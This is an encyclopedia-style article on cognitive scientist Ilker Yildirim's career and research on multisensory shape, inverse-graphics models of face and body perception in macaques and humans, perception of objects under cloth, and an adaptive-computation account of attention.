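# Ilker Yildirim: Career and Work on Perception, World Models and What Language Models Know

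## Yildirim's training, his Yale laboratory and the ideas behind his work

Ilker Yildirim is a cognitive scientist at Yale University who builds computer models of how people and monkeys see, and tests them against behavior and recordings from neurons. He is known for arguing that the brain uses the light reaching the eye to work out what is physically there, including the shape, orientation and stiffness of objects and what they will do next, rather than only sorting images into categories. His models cover faces, bodies, liquids, cloth and attention. With the philosopher L. A. Paul, he has also extended the argument to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually trained further to follow instructions.

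### Career

Yildirim took his undergraduate and master's degrees in computer science at Boğaziçi University in Turkey. He then did a doctorate with Robert Jacobs in the departments of brain and cognitive sciences and of computer science at the University of Rochester, according to the Vision Sciences Society's prize announcement, *2026 Elsevier/VSS Young Investigator Award*. *Ilker Yildirim*, his entry in the user-edited academic family tree Neurotree, dates the doctorate to 2009–2014 and gives the thesis title as *From Perception to Conception: Learning Multisensory Representations*.

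Yildirim then did postdoctoral research with Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT and Winrich Freiwald at The Rockefeller University. Tenenbaum's group models thinking as probabilistic inference, and Freiwald records neural activity in the areas of the monkey brain that respond to faces. Yildirim's later work draws on both lines of research.

Yildirim was an assistant professor of psychology at Yale by March 2020, when *A new model of vision* (Trafton, 2020) described his model of face perception in MIT News, and he held the same rank in May 2026. Yale's catalog lists him under *Psychology* and among the assistant professors of the *Interdepartmental Neuroscience Program*, which trains doctoral students from across the university.

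### Seeing and touching the same object

A person who has only seen an object can often find it later by touch alone. Yildirim's doctoral research defended the view that the brain uses both senses to form a single description of the object's shape, one that is specific to neither sense. He and Jacobs called this the Multisensory Hypothesis. There are at least two other possible explanations. The brain might turn what the hand feels into a mental picture and compare pictures, or it might turn what the eye saw into an expected feel.

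In *Transfer of object category knowledge across visual and haptic modalities* (2013), Yildirim and Jacobs found that people who learn to sort objects by sight can also sort them by touch, and vice versa. Erdogan, Yildirim and Jacobs then studied the shape descriptions themselves in *Transfer of object shape knowledge across visual and haptic modalities* (2014). They designed 16 objects, each a cylinder with one of two possible parts attached at each of four fixed places. They 3D-printed copies about 11.5 cm long for people to handle.

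Thirty Rochester students rated the similarity of pairs of these objects from 1 to 7. One group saw pictures of both objects. Another reached under a curtain and felt both. A third saw one object and felt the other, and the last group saw and felt both. Everyone did four blocks of trials, and each block covered all 136 pairs, including each object paired with itself. The researchers threw out the first block as practice and dropped two students whose ratings were erratic, which left seven people in each group.

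The similarity ratings hardly depended on which sense people used. The average correlation between one person who had only seen the objects and another who had only felt them was 0.83, higher than the 0.76 between two people who had only felt them, probably because judgments by touch are noisier. Once the researchers averaged the ratings within each group, the lowest correlation between any two groups was 0.97. They also used a statistical method to infer the hidden features that could have produced the ratings. For every group it recovered the same four yes-or-no features, which matched the four places where the objects' parts varied.

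This result is fairly easy to get with these objects, though, because they differ only in four parts. Anyone who counts shared parts, by sight or touch, will give ratings like these. Seven people per group is also a small sample, and matching ratings do not rule out that people convert what they feel into mental images. Erdogan and colleagues warned that a list of parts cannot fully describe an object, because it leaves out how the parts are arranged. For example, people notice at once when someone scrambles the features of a face, even though the parts are the same.

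The experiment matters for Yildirim's later work mostly because of the model that went with it. Erdogan, Yildirim and Jacobs (2015), in *From Sensory Signals to Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations*, proposed that any system able to do what their subjects did needs three components, and they built one of each:

- A language for describing objects independently of any sense. Theirs was a grammar of shapes, with rules for which parts an object has and where they go.
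- A forward model for each sense, which turns a description into what that sense would receive. For sight they used graphics software that drew the object from three sides. For touch they used a simulated human hand that closed on the object 24 times from different directions and returned 16 finger-joint angles each time.
- A procedure for running the forward models in reverse, from sensation back to description.

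The reverse step is a guided search. The program proposes a description, computes what the eye or hand would receive from it, and compares that with the actual input. Descriptions score higher if they fit the input well and if they are simpler. A single adjustable number sets how much fit counts relative to simplicity. For all 16 objects, the best-scoring description was exactly right, and it was the same whether the program had received the pictures, the grasps or both. The grammar already contained all the parts, so the program faced a far easier problem than a person seeing or touching an unfamiliar object. The authors acknowledged this, noting that recognizing shape in general was unsolved and that they had deliberately chosen a small set of objects.

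Much of Yildirim's later work draws on this design. A description that isn't tied to one sense describes the object itself, and a system that has one can use it for tasks it wasn't trained to do. An earlier model by Yildirim and Jacobs, in *A Rational Analysis of the Acquisition of Multisensory Representations*, could predict the input to a sense that was receiving none, such as how an object would feel from how it looked. Yildirim and Jacobs (2014), in *Learning Multisensory Representations for Auditory-Visual Transfer of Sequence Category Knowledge*, extended the approach to sequences that people see or hear. At Yale, Yildirim kept the description and the forward model, and asked whether the brain has them too.

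### Working back from an image to a scene

A cup seen from directly above appears as a circle with a short bar at its edge, which looks very little like the same cup from the side. People still see a cup, see where to put their fingers, and can tell that the coffee will spill if someone tips it.

A generative model is a model of how causes in the world, such as shape, pose and light, produce what the senses receive. The forward models of the touch experiment are examples. Given a cup, an angle and a lamp, a generative model of vision returns an image. Perception has to go the other way, and there the image alone does not settle the matter, since a small hand mirror lying on the table has nearly the same outline. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to weigh the candidates. With S for a scene and I for the image, it reads:

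P(S | I) = P(I | S) × P(S) / P(I)

The prior, P(S), is how probable the scene is before the image is seen. The generative model supplies the likelihood, P(I | S), which is how probable the image would be if that scene were the real one. P(I) is the same for every candidate scene and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

To take invented numbers, suppose the object on the breakfast table is a cup in 98 percent of cases and a hand mirror in the rest, and that a cup gives this outline from one viewpoint in 20 and a mirror from one in two. The cup then scores 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 and the mirror 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010. The probability of a cup is 0.049 divided by 0.059, or about 83 percent. A cup is less likely than a mirror to give this outline, but cups are so much more common that the object is still probably a cup.

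Analysis by synthesis means perceiving an image by finding the causes from which a generative model would produce it. When the generative model is a computer graphics program that turns 3D scenes into images, this is usually called inverse graphics.

The main rival to inverse graphics in vision science is the deep convolutional network, a layered neural network for images that researchers usually train to name objects or recognize individuals. They show it thousands of labeled photographs and adjust its connections until it labels every cup "cup." The correct label is the same whichever way the cup's handle points, so the training doesn't reward the network for tracking the handle's direction, though its middle layers may keep some of that information anyway. Researchers therefore need measurements to tell whether a brain area works more like such a network or more like inverse graphics,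 and much of Yildirim's research is an attempt to provide them.

His own term for what a brain needs is a structure-preserving representation, one whose parts relate to one another as the parts of the represented thing do. Mathematicians call such a correspondence a homomorphism. Let w be a state of the world, φ(w) its representation, T a change in the world, such as a quarter turn of the cup, and T′ the matching operation on the representation. Structure is preserved if

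φ(T(w)) = T′(φ(w))

Turning the cup and then looking at it gives the same result as looking at it first and then turning it in the mind. The label "cup" fails this test because it stays the same however the cup turns and doesn't represent a handle whose position could change.

Yildirim uses "world model" to mean a causal, structure-preserving representation of things and processes in the world. Common usage in AI is broader and can include any network that predicts what comes next. The research program's central hypothesis is that the brain builds and manipulates world models, according to *Uncovering algorithms of visual cognition with structure-preserving representations*, a conference tutorial by Yildirim, Belledonne and Bi (2025).

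Speed is a difficulty. Erdogan and colleagues could not compute the answer to Bayes' rule exactly even for 16 simple objects, so their program approximated it by repeatedly guessing and checking. People take in a face in a fraction of a second. To work faster, Yildirim's models of faces and bodies use a network trained to do the inversion quickly.

### The laboratory at Yale

Yildirim directs the Cognitive and Neural Computation Laboratory, which is mainly a modeling group. Its members write generative models as probabilistic programs, which make random choices and can be run in reverse by other software to infer causes from results. They combine these with graphics engines, physics engines and neural networks, and check the models against psychophysics (careful measurement of what people perceive under controlled conditions), human brain imaging and recordings from monkeys. Aalap Shah, a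 doctoral student in the group, told the student newspaper, the Yale Daily News, that some of the theories they test are new and others are ones the field had abandoned as too difficult or implausible (*Two Yale professors win Young Investigator Research Program Award*, 2021).

Tenenbaum and Freiwald kept collaborating with Yildirim after he left their laboratories, and were senior authors on the 2020 study of face perception. Mario Belledonne joined that study as a Yale graduate student and later taught the 2025 tutorial with Yildirim. Yildirim and the doctoral student Hakan Yilmaz led the work on bodies, which compared a model with recordings from macaques. *How Monkeys - and Machines - See in 3D*, an article from the MGHPCC computing center, describes that work. The postdoctoral researcher Wenyan Bi brought experience with cloth and other soft materials. Bi's personal research page lists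 several papers on these materials with Yildirim and Brian Scholl, a Yale psychologist who studies perception. L. A. Paul, a member of Yale's philosophy department who is also affiliated with psychology, co-wrote Yildirim's article on what LLMs know.

Yildirim also teaches a course called Algorithms of the Mind, for which, the Vision Sciences Society remarks, he is "renowned at Yale".

Two early-career grants have paid for much of this. In 2021 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research gave him $450,000 over three years to study attention in complex, changing scenes, one of 36 awards from more than 175 applications. Discussing the award with the Yale Daily News, Yildirim said that most psychologists see a trade-off between engineering and explaining the mind, but that his group had been surprised to find the reverse. The better its models explained the experience of seeing, the more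 promising they looked as tools for building safer and more flexible AI. He gave no example, but the remark shows that he was thinking about the link to AI safety early on.

The second grant is a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) scheme for early-career faculty, and runs from September 2025 to August 2030. A copy of the award record, NSF's *Reverse-engineering neural mechanisms of object cognition with multilevel computational modeling*, lists a total of $603,800, though another listing shows up to $302,000. The abstract gives the example of a child building a tower of blocks. A person watching receives the same light as a camera but also grasps whether the tower is stable and which block the child is about to place. Three studies will compare rival models of how the brain does this, using data from people and monkeys and a large new set of recordings from electrodes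 inside the human brain. According to the abstract, the results may also help in building AI systems that interact safely with people and are better aligned with them.

### The 2026 award lecture

On May 18, 2026, Yildirim received the Elsevier/VSS Young Investigator Award, which the Vision Sciences Society gives to an early-career vision scientist for outstanding contributions to the field. His lecture was titled "How to model the mind simultaneously across the computational, algorithmic, and neural levels". The three levels come from the vision scientist David Marr. When someone sees a cup, the computational level is the problem of recovering a solid object from a flat image. The algorithmic level is the steps and intermediate representations that solve the problem, and the neural level is the cells that carry out those steps. Researchers often work at one level and leave the others to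 colleagues. Yildirim wants a single model to cover all three, so the same program has to predict both what people report and how individual neurons fire.

In the abstract that the Vision Sciences Society printed, Yildirim describes structure-preserving representations as central to his program and says his group has tested them in object perception, intuitive physics (the everyday sense of how things fall, bend and flow) and goal-driven attention. He claims that these models are easier to interpret than the alternatives and predict neural activity better, and recordings could prove the second claim wrong. Ordinary neural networks have a larger role in the work than the contrast with naming suggests. Yildirim presents the work as a way to combine training on tasks with preserving structure, and his model of face perception is partly a trained network.

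## How the brain might recover 3D faces and bodies from images

People and monkeys perceive much of what is in front of them within about 150 milliseconds. Neurons are slow, so only a short chain of steps fits into that time. If analysis by synthesis works by guessing and checking, as the program in the touch experiment did, it would need too many rounds, because a face varies in hundreds of ways. Working versions had typically been too slow for real-time perception, and nobody had a clear idea of how they might map onto the brain's circuits.

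Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, proposed a way around the search. They trained a neural network on images from a graphics program, so that it learned to get from an image back to the scene in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and every later image is cheap. (Yildirim kept the slower, step-by-step kind of inference for harder problems, such as objects hidden under cloth.)

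### Running a graphics program backward

The graphics program draws a face in stages, starting with an identity, meaning which person it is. The identity determines a 3D shape and a texture, which is the coloring of the skin. Given the head's pose and the lighting, the program computes maps of the visible surface, which record details such as the skin's slant at each point, and then uses these maps to compute the image. The network has to go through these stages in reverse, from the image to the surface, then to shape and texture, then to the person.

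Since the program made every training image, the correct answers are known exactly. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, trained a more recent network of this type, and their description shows what the answers consist of. Each of about 3.3 million faces came with 508 numbers: 199 for shape, 199 for texture, 100 for expression, 4 for pose, and 3 each for the brightness and direction of the light. Training reduced this error:

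error = Σ_g (1/d_g) Σ_k (ŷ_gk − y_gk)² / σ²_gk

Here y is a true value, ŷ is the network's estimate, g runs over the six groups, d_g is the count of numbers in group g, and σ² is how much a value normally varies. Dividing by d_g keeps the 199 shape numbers from outweighing the three numbers for light direction.

Guo and colleagues trained a recognition network on the same kind of synthetic faces. They generated 8,631 identities, rendered 363 images of each, and scored the network only on whether it identified the right person. Tracking which way a head is turned doesn't improve the recognition network's score, whereas the inverse graphics network has to output that direction.

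The graphics program is used only during training. Yildirim therefore proposes that the stages of visual processing resemble the stages of a graphics program in reverse. This doesn't require the brain to draw pictures of faces while a person looks at them.

### The face areas of the macaque

In macaques, inferotemporal cortex, a region late in the visual pathway, contains several patches whose neurons respond more to faces than to other things. These patches form a rough sequence. In the middle patches, neurons mostly respond to a face in a particular view, so two strangers in profile produce more similar activity than one person seen in profile and from the front. Further forward, in the anterior lateral patch, left and right profiles produce similar activity. In the anterior medial patch, activity depends mostly on who the person is, even when the view changes somewhat.

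Inverse graphics can explain this order. Maps of the visible surface depend on the viewpoint, because turning the head brings different skin into view, but the head's shape and texture stay the same as it turns.

Yildirim and colleagues tested the model with 175 images of 25 people in seven poses, comparing it with recordings from all three levels. The usual way to make such a comparison is representational similarity analysis. For each pair of images i and j, the researcher correlates the activity they produce across all the recorded neurons:

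S_ij = corr(r_i, r_j)

where r_i is the list of firing rates for image i. With 175 images there are 15,225 pairs. The researcher computes the same table for the units in a layer of the model and checks whether the two tables agree. This avoids having to decide which artificial unit corresponds to which neuron.

Yildirim and colleagues report that the model fitted the neural data better than the leading computer vision models of the time. But two systems can group images in the same way using different computations, so such a match narrows down the format of the information more than it identifies the procedure that produced it. It also does not show that the animal uses the information. Researchers know that the face patches affect what monkeys see, because electrically stimulating them distorts the appearance of faces but not of other objects. A more demanding test of inverse graphics would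 be to stimulate neurons that seem to represent shape and see whether the face appears to change in shape but not in pose or lighting.

### Recognizing faces and seeing a hollow mask

If people's visual systems also recover shape and texture, the same faces should be easy or hard to tell apart for the model and for people. Yildirim and colleagues found that the model again fit people's face recognition behavior better than the computer vision models did.

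They also tried the model on the hollow-face illusion. The inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face bulging toward the viewer, even to people who know it is hollow. Under Bayes' rule, this happens because hollow faces are so rare that almost any other explanation of the image is more probable. A bulging face lit from the opposite direction can produce nearly the same shading, so people see a normal face and misjudge where the light comes from.

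The model reproduces the illusion. This is not very surprising, because a network trained only on faces that bulge outward will tend to output one. But it does show how a system that never explicitly calculates with Bayes' rule can acquire a prior from its training images. The illusion also involves depth and lighting, which a recognition network doesn't output. To get a prediction from such a network, researchers would have to add a way to read depth out of it.

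### From faces to bodies

Faces are a favorable case for the theory because they all have roughly the same layout and people are unusually good at perceiving them. Bodies are harder because they bend. An arm can hide behind the back or point at the viewer, which greatly changes the body's outline. In *Multiarea processing in body patches of the primate inferotemporal cortex*, Yilmaz, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether the macaque's body areas also run a graphics program in reverse.

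Their model, the Body Inference Network (BIN), takes a flat image of a body and estimates its shape, posture, rotation and the viewpoint. It learned from images of human and monkey bodies labeled with 3D data, as Neuroscience News' *Inverse Graphics* explains. The neural data came from single neurons in two places, the middle and the anterior body patches of the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain. Neurons in the anterior patch carry more information about posture and identity that survives a change of viewpoint. While the researchers recorded, the monkeys looked at the Monkey View Set, a collection of computer-generated monkeys with different builds, postures and viewpoints, according to Yale Scientific's *What’s In a Monkey’s Mind?*

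The first of the study's three comparisons was between BIN and the graphics program. Training the network to infer 3D bodies from images was enough to make its successive stages match the program's in reverse order. The network's stages go from the image to a "2.5D" stage, which depends less on the viewpoint than the image does, and then to a 3D body, which depends on it much less. Yilmaz and colleagues describe this order as emerging spontaneously.

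The second result came from comparing neurons with the stages of the graphics program itself, and the same reversed order appeared across the two body patches. This may be the most useful of the three results because it depends less on the details of one trained network.

The third comparison was of the brain with BIN and with the dominant vision models, some trained on labeled images and some on unlabeled ones. BIN matched the progression from the middle to the anterior patch better than any of the other models, and none of them matched the graphics program in reverse.

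Yildirim told Yale Scientific that the computations seem to happen spontaneously, since the monkeys were only looking passively. That is a reasonable inference about effort, but it leaves open whether a monkey relies on these neurons when it judges, say, which way another monkey is about to move. Also, with only two patches, the models have to get just one step right, from an earlier area to a later one.

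Evidence from people is more limited. *Natural scenes reveal diverse representations of 2D and 3D body pose* (2024) found signals for 3D pose that didn't depend on viewpoint in two body-selective regions of the human brain. Tolerance for changes in view increased from back to front, as in macaques. These findings are consistent with inverse graphics, but also with other ways of working out a 3D pose.

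Calbick, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for efficient inverse graphics in the human brain*, tested the face model on recordings from electrodes in 60 epilepsy patients. Each patient's electrodes were in different places, and different groups of patients saw different sets of faces, so the researchers used a shared set of images, which included faces and other things, to find the electrodes that carried information about faces and assign them to brain regions. The model's similarity tables correlated significantly with those from the patients, especially between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the face appeared. This is a conference abstract, and it reports no comparison with a recognition network, so it doesn't show which model explains human face areas better. The timing is also rather late for a model designed to explain what people see in the first 150 milliseconds.

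### Could training for recognition explain the same areas?

The rival account is simpler in one respect, because it needs no 3D description. Someone takes a deep convolutional network trained to name all sorts of objects, and describes each image by its activity f in one of the late layers. A neuron's response is then a weighted sum:

r = c · f

The weights c define the neuron's preferred axis, the direction in the network's space along which its firing increases. Several groups have found that this model predicts activity across inferotemporal cortex quite well, including in the face patches. On this view, face neurons are ordinary object neurons that respond most strongly to objects in the part of the space where faces lie.

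Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties*, tested recognition networks on simulated versions of four earlier experiments on macaque face areas. The top layers resembled the anterior medial patch fairly well, but the networks matched the middle patch less well. Neurons in the middle patch respond more to a face's shape than to its coloring, averaging 0.29 on a scale where positive scores mean a preference for shape. The top layer scored −0.27, and even the first layer reached only 0.12. Neurons in the middle patch also respond to contrasts in brightness around the eyes and nose, while the artificial units mostly responded to contrasts involving the forehead, the largest part of the test faces. Different layers matched different properties, but no single layer matched them all.

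This partly supports Yildirim's account. Recognition networks match the brain well near the end of the process, where both theories predict that identity matters, but poorly at the intermediate stages, where the predictions of inverse graphics are more distinctive. Raman and Hosoya caution that a brain area might correspond to a mixture of network layers, in which case a search for a single matching layer would miss the correspondence.

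The competing accounts have so far been most closely matched on people's judgments. Guo and colleagues trained six networks with the same architecture, varying the task and the training images. One network learned to invert a graphics program. Two identified faces, and two were autoencoders, which compress an image and then redraw it. In each of these pairs, one network was trained on synthetic faces and the other on real photographs. The sixth named everyday objects in photographs. The researchers then asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked.

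With randomly chosen synthetic faces seen from the front, all six networks predicted the answers about equally well, so the researchers also searched for pairs on which the networks disagreed. The networks' accuracy did differ on these pairs, but which networks predicted best depended on the faces. Egger, Siegel and colleagues, including Yildirim, had similarly argued for using distorted images in a 2020 conference abstract, *Inverse Rendering Best Explains Face Perception Under Extreme Illuminations*, because rival models make much the same predictions for typical images.

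| Faces people compared | Networks that predicted their judgments best |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, seen from the front | Inverse graphics, object naming, and both networks trained on photographs of faces |
| Synthetic, in varied poses | Inverse graphics, and the autoencoder trained on photographs |
| Photorealistic | Face identification trained on photographs, and object naming |

Over all the conditions, inverse graphics, face identification from photographs and object naming were statistically tied and did better than the other three. None came close to the limit set by how consistent people's own judgments are.

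The fairest single comparison is between the inverse graphics and identification networks when both had learned from synthetic faces. The inverse graphics network did clearly better on the pairs chosen for disagreement, whether the faces looked straight ahead or in varied directions. However, these were the kind of faces it had learned from, and it lost its lead when the faces looked like photographs. Nobody has the true 3D shape and lighting for millions of ordinary photographs, so it is hard to give an inverse graphics network the same training as its rivals. Familiarity with computer-generated images could also explain some of BIN's advantage in the body study, since it learned from bodies with 3D labels and was tested on computer-generated monkeys.

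Recent recordings from macaques pose a problem for both accounts. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys at least a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects, and measured each face neuron's preferred axis separately for the two kinds of image. The two axes should match if r = c · f holds with fixed weights, but they were almost unrelated. The mismatch developed over time. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, both axes pointed toward faces in general. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed, a switch that objects did not cause. In 62 percent of neurons in the middle patch, it clearly reversed along the main dimensions, and the neurons became sensitive to finer features that distinguish one face from another.

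A decoder trained on the early activity failed completely at reconstructing faces from the later activity, and vice versa. With enough neurons, the later activity was better for telling faces apart. Shi and colleagues conclude that the neurons first detect a face and then identify it. They think connections within the middle patch cause the switch, because it happens there before it happens further forward, which rules out feedback from those later areas.

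They present this as a challenge to standard feedforward networks, in which activity passes once from the first layer to the last. Yildirim's face model also works in one pass, so it has no obvious way to produce a switch either. Averaging a neuron's activity over the whole response would blend the two codes, and a model could match the blend without matching either code. The late code might still describe 3D shape and texture, which Shi and colleagues did not test. Guo and colleagues suggest trying recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another and could refine a first estimate of shape and texture over time. That would bring back some of the repeated correction that the single pass was meant to replace.

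## Simulating hidden objects and deciding what to attend to

When a dust sheet covers a chair, the visible edges and shading belong to the sheet, but people can usually tell that there is a chair underneath. Yildirim's face model needs only one pass because its network has already learned how images of faces relate to 3D heads. A network could learn how chairs look under sheets in the same way, but it would also have to learn how they look in the rain, under cloudy water and behind colored plastic. The alternative is to work out during perception how a sheet would change a chair's appearance.

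### Matching objects under cloth

Yildirim, Siegel and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of 3D shape integrates intuitive physics and analysis-by-synthesis*, tested this idea on 174 people. On each of 120 trials, a person saw a computer-generated object covered in cloth and had to pick out the same object, turned to a different angle, from two uncovered ones. The objects came from ten categories, such as airplanes, chairs, guitars and tables. In half the trials both choices came from the same category, which made them harder to tell apart. Other participants did the same trials without the cloth. The images stayed up for one second, two seconds or until the person answered, and each person took part in only one of the six combinations of cloth or no cloth and viewing time.

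The researchers call their model physics-based analysis by synthesis. Suppose the covered object is an office chair, and the choices are that chair and a dining chair. The model runs once for each choice, and each run tries to explain the covered image using shapes that resemble that choice. One round goes as follows:

1. The model guesses a shape and a rotation. The shape comes from a list of the four objects in a large database that most resemble the choice, leaving out the choice itself.
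2. A physics engine drops a square cloth, made of 210 × 210 particles, over the rotated shape and lets it settle.
3. A graphics program renders an image of the result.
4. The model compares this image with the one it is trying to explain and gives the guess a score.
5. It uses all the scores so far to choose the next guess.

After each round, the model favors whichever choice has produced the better-scoring guess. The score comes from Bayes' rule. With S for the shape, R for the rotation, I for the observed image and I′ for the rendered one, it reads:

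P(S, R | I) ∝ P(I | I′) × P(S) × P(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior P(S) favors the shapes most like the uncovered choice, and P(R) treats all the allowed rotations as equally likely. The likelihood is:

P(I | I′) ∝ exp(−Σ_i |f_i(I) − f_i(I′)|)

Here f_i(I) is the response of unit i in a late layer of AlexNet, a deep convolutional network from 2012 trained to name objects in photographs. The model adds up the differences between the responses to the two images, and the probability falls exponentially as the total grows. The model normally compares these responses instead of pixels because turning the chair slightly can rearrange every wrinkle in the cloth, so a nearly correct guess could look wrong almost everywhere.

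Each step down the list of four shapes lowers the log probability by as much as 75 extra units of image difference would. Yildirim and colleagues set that scale by hand so that the prior and the likelihood would have comparable influence, so the result is better read as a ranking of guesses than as a calibrated probability.

One cloth simulation took between 3 and 40 seconds on a graphics processor, so it matters which guess the model tries next. The model uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a smooth function to the scores so far. For every untried guess, this function gives a likely score and the uncertainty of that score. The model then tries the guess with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far. That might be a rotation close to one that scored well, or one in a region the model has hardly explored.

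### How people and the models compared

People were right 73 percent of the time when they saw covered objects for one second, and 93 percent of the time when they saw uncovered objects with no time limit. Guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers also tested three networks trained to name objects, and used the most accurate one, AlexNet, for the main comparison. It performed at chance on the covered trials where both choices came from the same category. Further training on thousands of images like those in the experiment helped mostly on the easier trials and left AlexNet near chance on the same-category trials.

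The model needed 48 rounds to match people's accuracy after one second of viewing, 80 after two seconds and 110 with unlimited time. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because people do better with more time, and any model that improves as it runs will need more rounds to match them.

Comparing individual trials is a better test because it shows whether the same ones are difficult for the model and for people. With unlimited time, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's was 0.55 for uncovered objects and 0.62 for covered ones. The ceiling was about 0.80, which is how well one random half of the participants predicted the other, so the model doesn't capture a good deal of what makes a trial hard. The further-trained network did just as well for uncovered objects. On covered trials with two objects of the same category, though, the model's correlation was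 0.44, while the further-trained network's accuracy was unrelated to people's. Trials that took the model more rounds also took people longer to answer.

Yildirim and colleagues then replaced the AlexNet comparison with one that used raw pixels. The pixel version needed about 30 more rounds to reach human accuracy. Unlike people, it did equally well with and without the cloth on same-category trials. The best account of people's judgments therefore combined simulation with AlexNet features, although AlexNet failed the hardest trials by itself.

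The comparison favored the model, however. It used the same physics engine that made the images, with the correct lighting and the correct stiffness, weight and friction for the cloth. It also had only four candidate shapes to consider for each choice. People did not have the exact settings, and the networks had no built-in physics. The researchers also demonstrated a version that searches a whole category without any uncovered objects to guide it. It found plausible shapes and poses, but they did not compare it with people.

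They also acknowledged that a network with enough of the right training could probably learn the task. Newer networks offer some practical support for this. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports networks that match human accuracy in experiments on 3D perception. These networks learn from sequences of views and information about how the viewer moved, rather than from object names. Covered objects would be a good next test for them.

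Other experiments support the more modest claim that people separate an object from the cloth on top of it. In *The Veiled Virgin illustrates visual segmentation of shape by cause* (2020), Phillips and Fleming found that people can distinguish bumps caused by a hidden object from the cloth's own folds. In *Seeing Soft Materials Draped Over Objects* (2022), Wong, Bi and colleagues asked 200 people to spot changes between images of draped objects. They were better at noticing changes that involved the structure of the object underneath. The brain could produce both results without simulating falling cloth step by step.

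### How detailed does a simulation have to be?

In their review *Visual Perception of Intuitive Physics and Its Computational Foundations*, Bi and Yildirim describe intuitive physics as a rapid and spontaneous part of vision. This is hard to reconcile with the brain simulating the fall of a 44,100-particle cloth a hundred times. If people do simulate, they probably do it much more roughly.

Yildirim had earlier worked with Bates, Tenenbaum and Battaglia on how people expect liquids to flow, using simulations that treat a liquid as a collection of particles. The number of particles can vary with the question. A few dozen might be enough to predict whether spilled coffee will reach a laptop, while predicting the shape of the splash accurately could take thousands.

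Judging the properties of a cloth probably needs finer detail than finding a chair beneath it. *Computational models reveal that intuitive physics underlies visual processing of soft objects* (Bi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studied how people see properties such as stiffness. People can tell that two differently folded cloths are the same unfamiliar fabric, and that a third is stiffer. The folds that make it harder to find a chair under a cloth are the main evidence about the fabric. They also depend on outside forces, so people looking at a sculpture of windblown cloth can't help imagining the wind.

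Even a rough simulation uses some computation, and most scenes contain many objects. The brain has to decide which of them deserve more work.

### Adaptive computation

Adaptive computation is Yildirim's account of attention, in which perceptual processing is divided among objects according to how much it affects the current decision. He developed it with Mario Belledonne, Eivinas Butkus and Brian Scholl. *Adaptive computation as a new mechanism of dynamic human attention* (Belledonne, Butkus and colleagues, 2026) tested the account with multiple object tracking, a standard laboratory task in which a person watches identical moving objects and keeps track of the few that the experimenter marked as targets at the start. Once the marks disappear, the targets look the same as the other objects, called distractors, so a person who loses track of a target can only guess which object it was.

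The model keeps several running hypotheses about where each object is and whether it is a target. It can improve these by proposing small revisions to its estimate of one object at a time, and each revision uses up some computation. To decide where to spend it, the model gives each object k a task relevance:

relevance_k = δπ_k × δS_k

The first factor, δπ_k, is how much the decision changes when the model processes object k further. In this task, the decision is which objects are targets. The second factor, δS_k, is how much that processing changes the model's estimate of the scene.

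Suppose one target is moving alone in a corner while another passes close to two distractors. The model's confidence that the first is a target is already 99 percent, and more processing will not change that, so its relevance is low. The second target's relevance is high because more processing might raise the model's confidence from 60 to 90 percent.

The rule also lowers a target's relevance when more processing would not help. Belledonne and colleagues simulated a target sliding directly over a stationary distractor. While the two overlapped completely, no amount of processing could move the probability from 50 percent, and the target's relevance fell. The model can then temporarily set that target aside and use the computation for others. A rule that always favored the most crowded target would instead direct computation to the overlapped one.

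Relevance controls both how much processing the model does in total and how it divides that processing among objects. The total rises when relevance is high. The division uses a softmax function, which turns scores into shares that add up to one:

share_k = exp(r_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j / τ)

Here r_k is the relevance score of object k, and τ, the temperature, sets how evenly the model spreads its processing across objects. As an invented example, suppose one object scores 3 and three others score 1 each. With τ = 1, the first gets 71 percent of the processing and the others get about 10 percent each. With τ = 3, the first gets 39 percent.

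### Flashed dots and felt effort

Most studies of tracking count how many targets people are still tracking at the end, which reveals little about where they attended during the movement. To measure this, Belledonne and colleagues flashed dots on the objects as they moved and recorded how often people noticed them. People should notice a dot more often if it appears where they are attending.

To get a prediction from the model, the researchers computed an attention centroid, the average position of the targets weighted by how much processing each was receiving. A dot closer to this point should be easier to notice. They compared this prediction with several simpler ones, each based on a rule specific to tracking:

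| Predictor of how often people notice a dot | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Distance from the attention centroid | about 0.70 |
| Distance from the plain center of the targets | 0.61 |
| Average distance from the distractors | 0.36 |
| Distance from the center of the display | 0.35 |
| Distance from the center of the targets, weighted by how near each is to a distractor | 0.25 |

The attention centroid explained about as much as the noise in the data allowed, and the plain center of the targets came fairly close. After the researchers removed what the two had in common, the attention centroid explained 27 percent of the remaining variance and the plain center only 4 percent.

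Pairs of simple rules were stronger competitors. When the model's total processing was low or moderate, a combination such as the center of the targets and the nearest distractor predicted detection about as well as the centroid did. The centroid was clearly better only when the load was high, explaining 70 percent of the variance against 53 to 62 percent for the pairs. That fits the theory, since deciding where to direct processing matters most when it is scarce. But it also means the evidence favoring adaptive computation over a good set of rules comes from the most demanding moments.

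Much of the model's success also depends on where the objects are. The amount of processing that the model gave to the object with the dot explained only about 13 percent of the variance by itself. The theory describes how processing is divided among objects, and it needs an added assumption to predict where in space people notice dots. The researchers also tested a second version of that assumption, in which every object attracts attention to its surroundings, and it explained 60 percent of the variance. They leave open which version is right.

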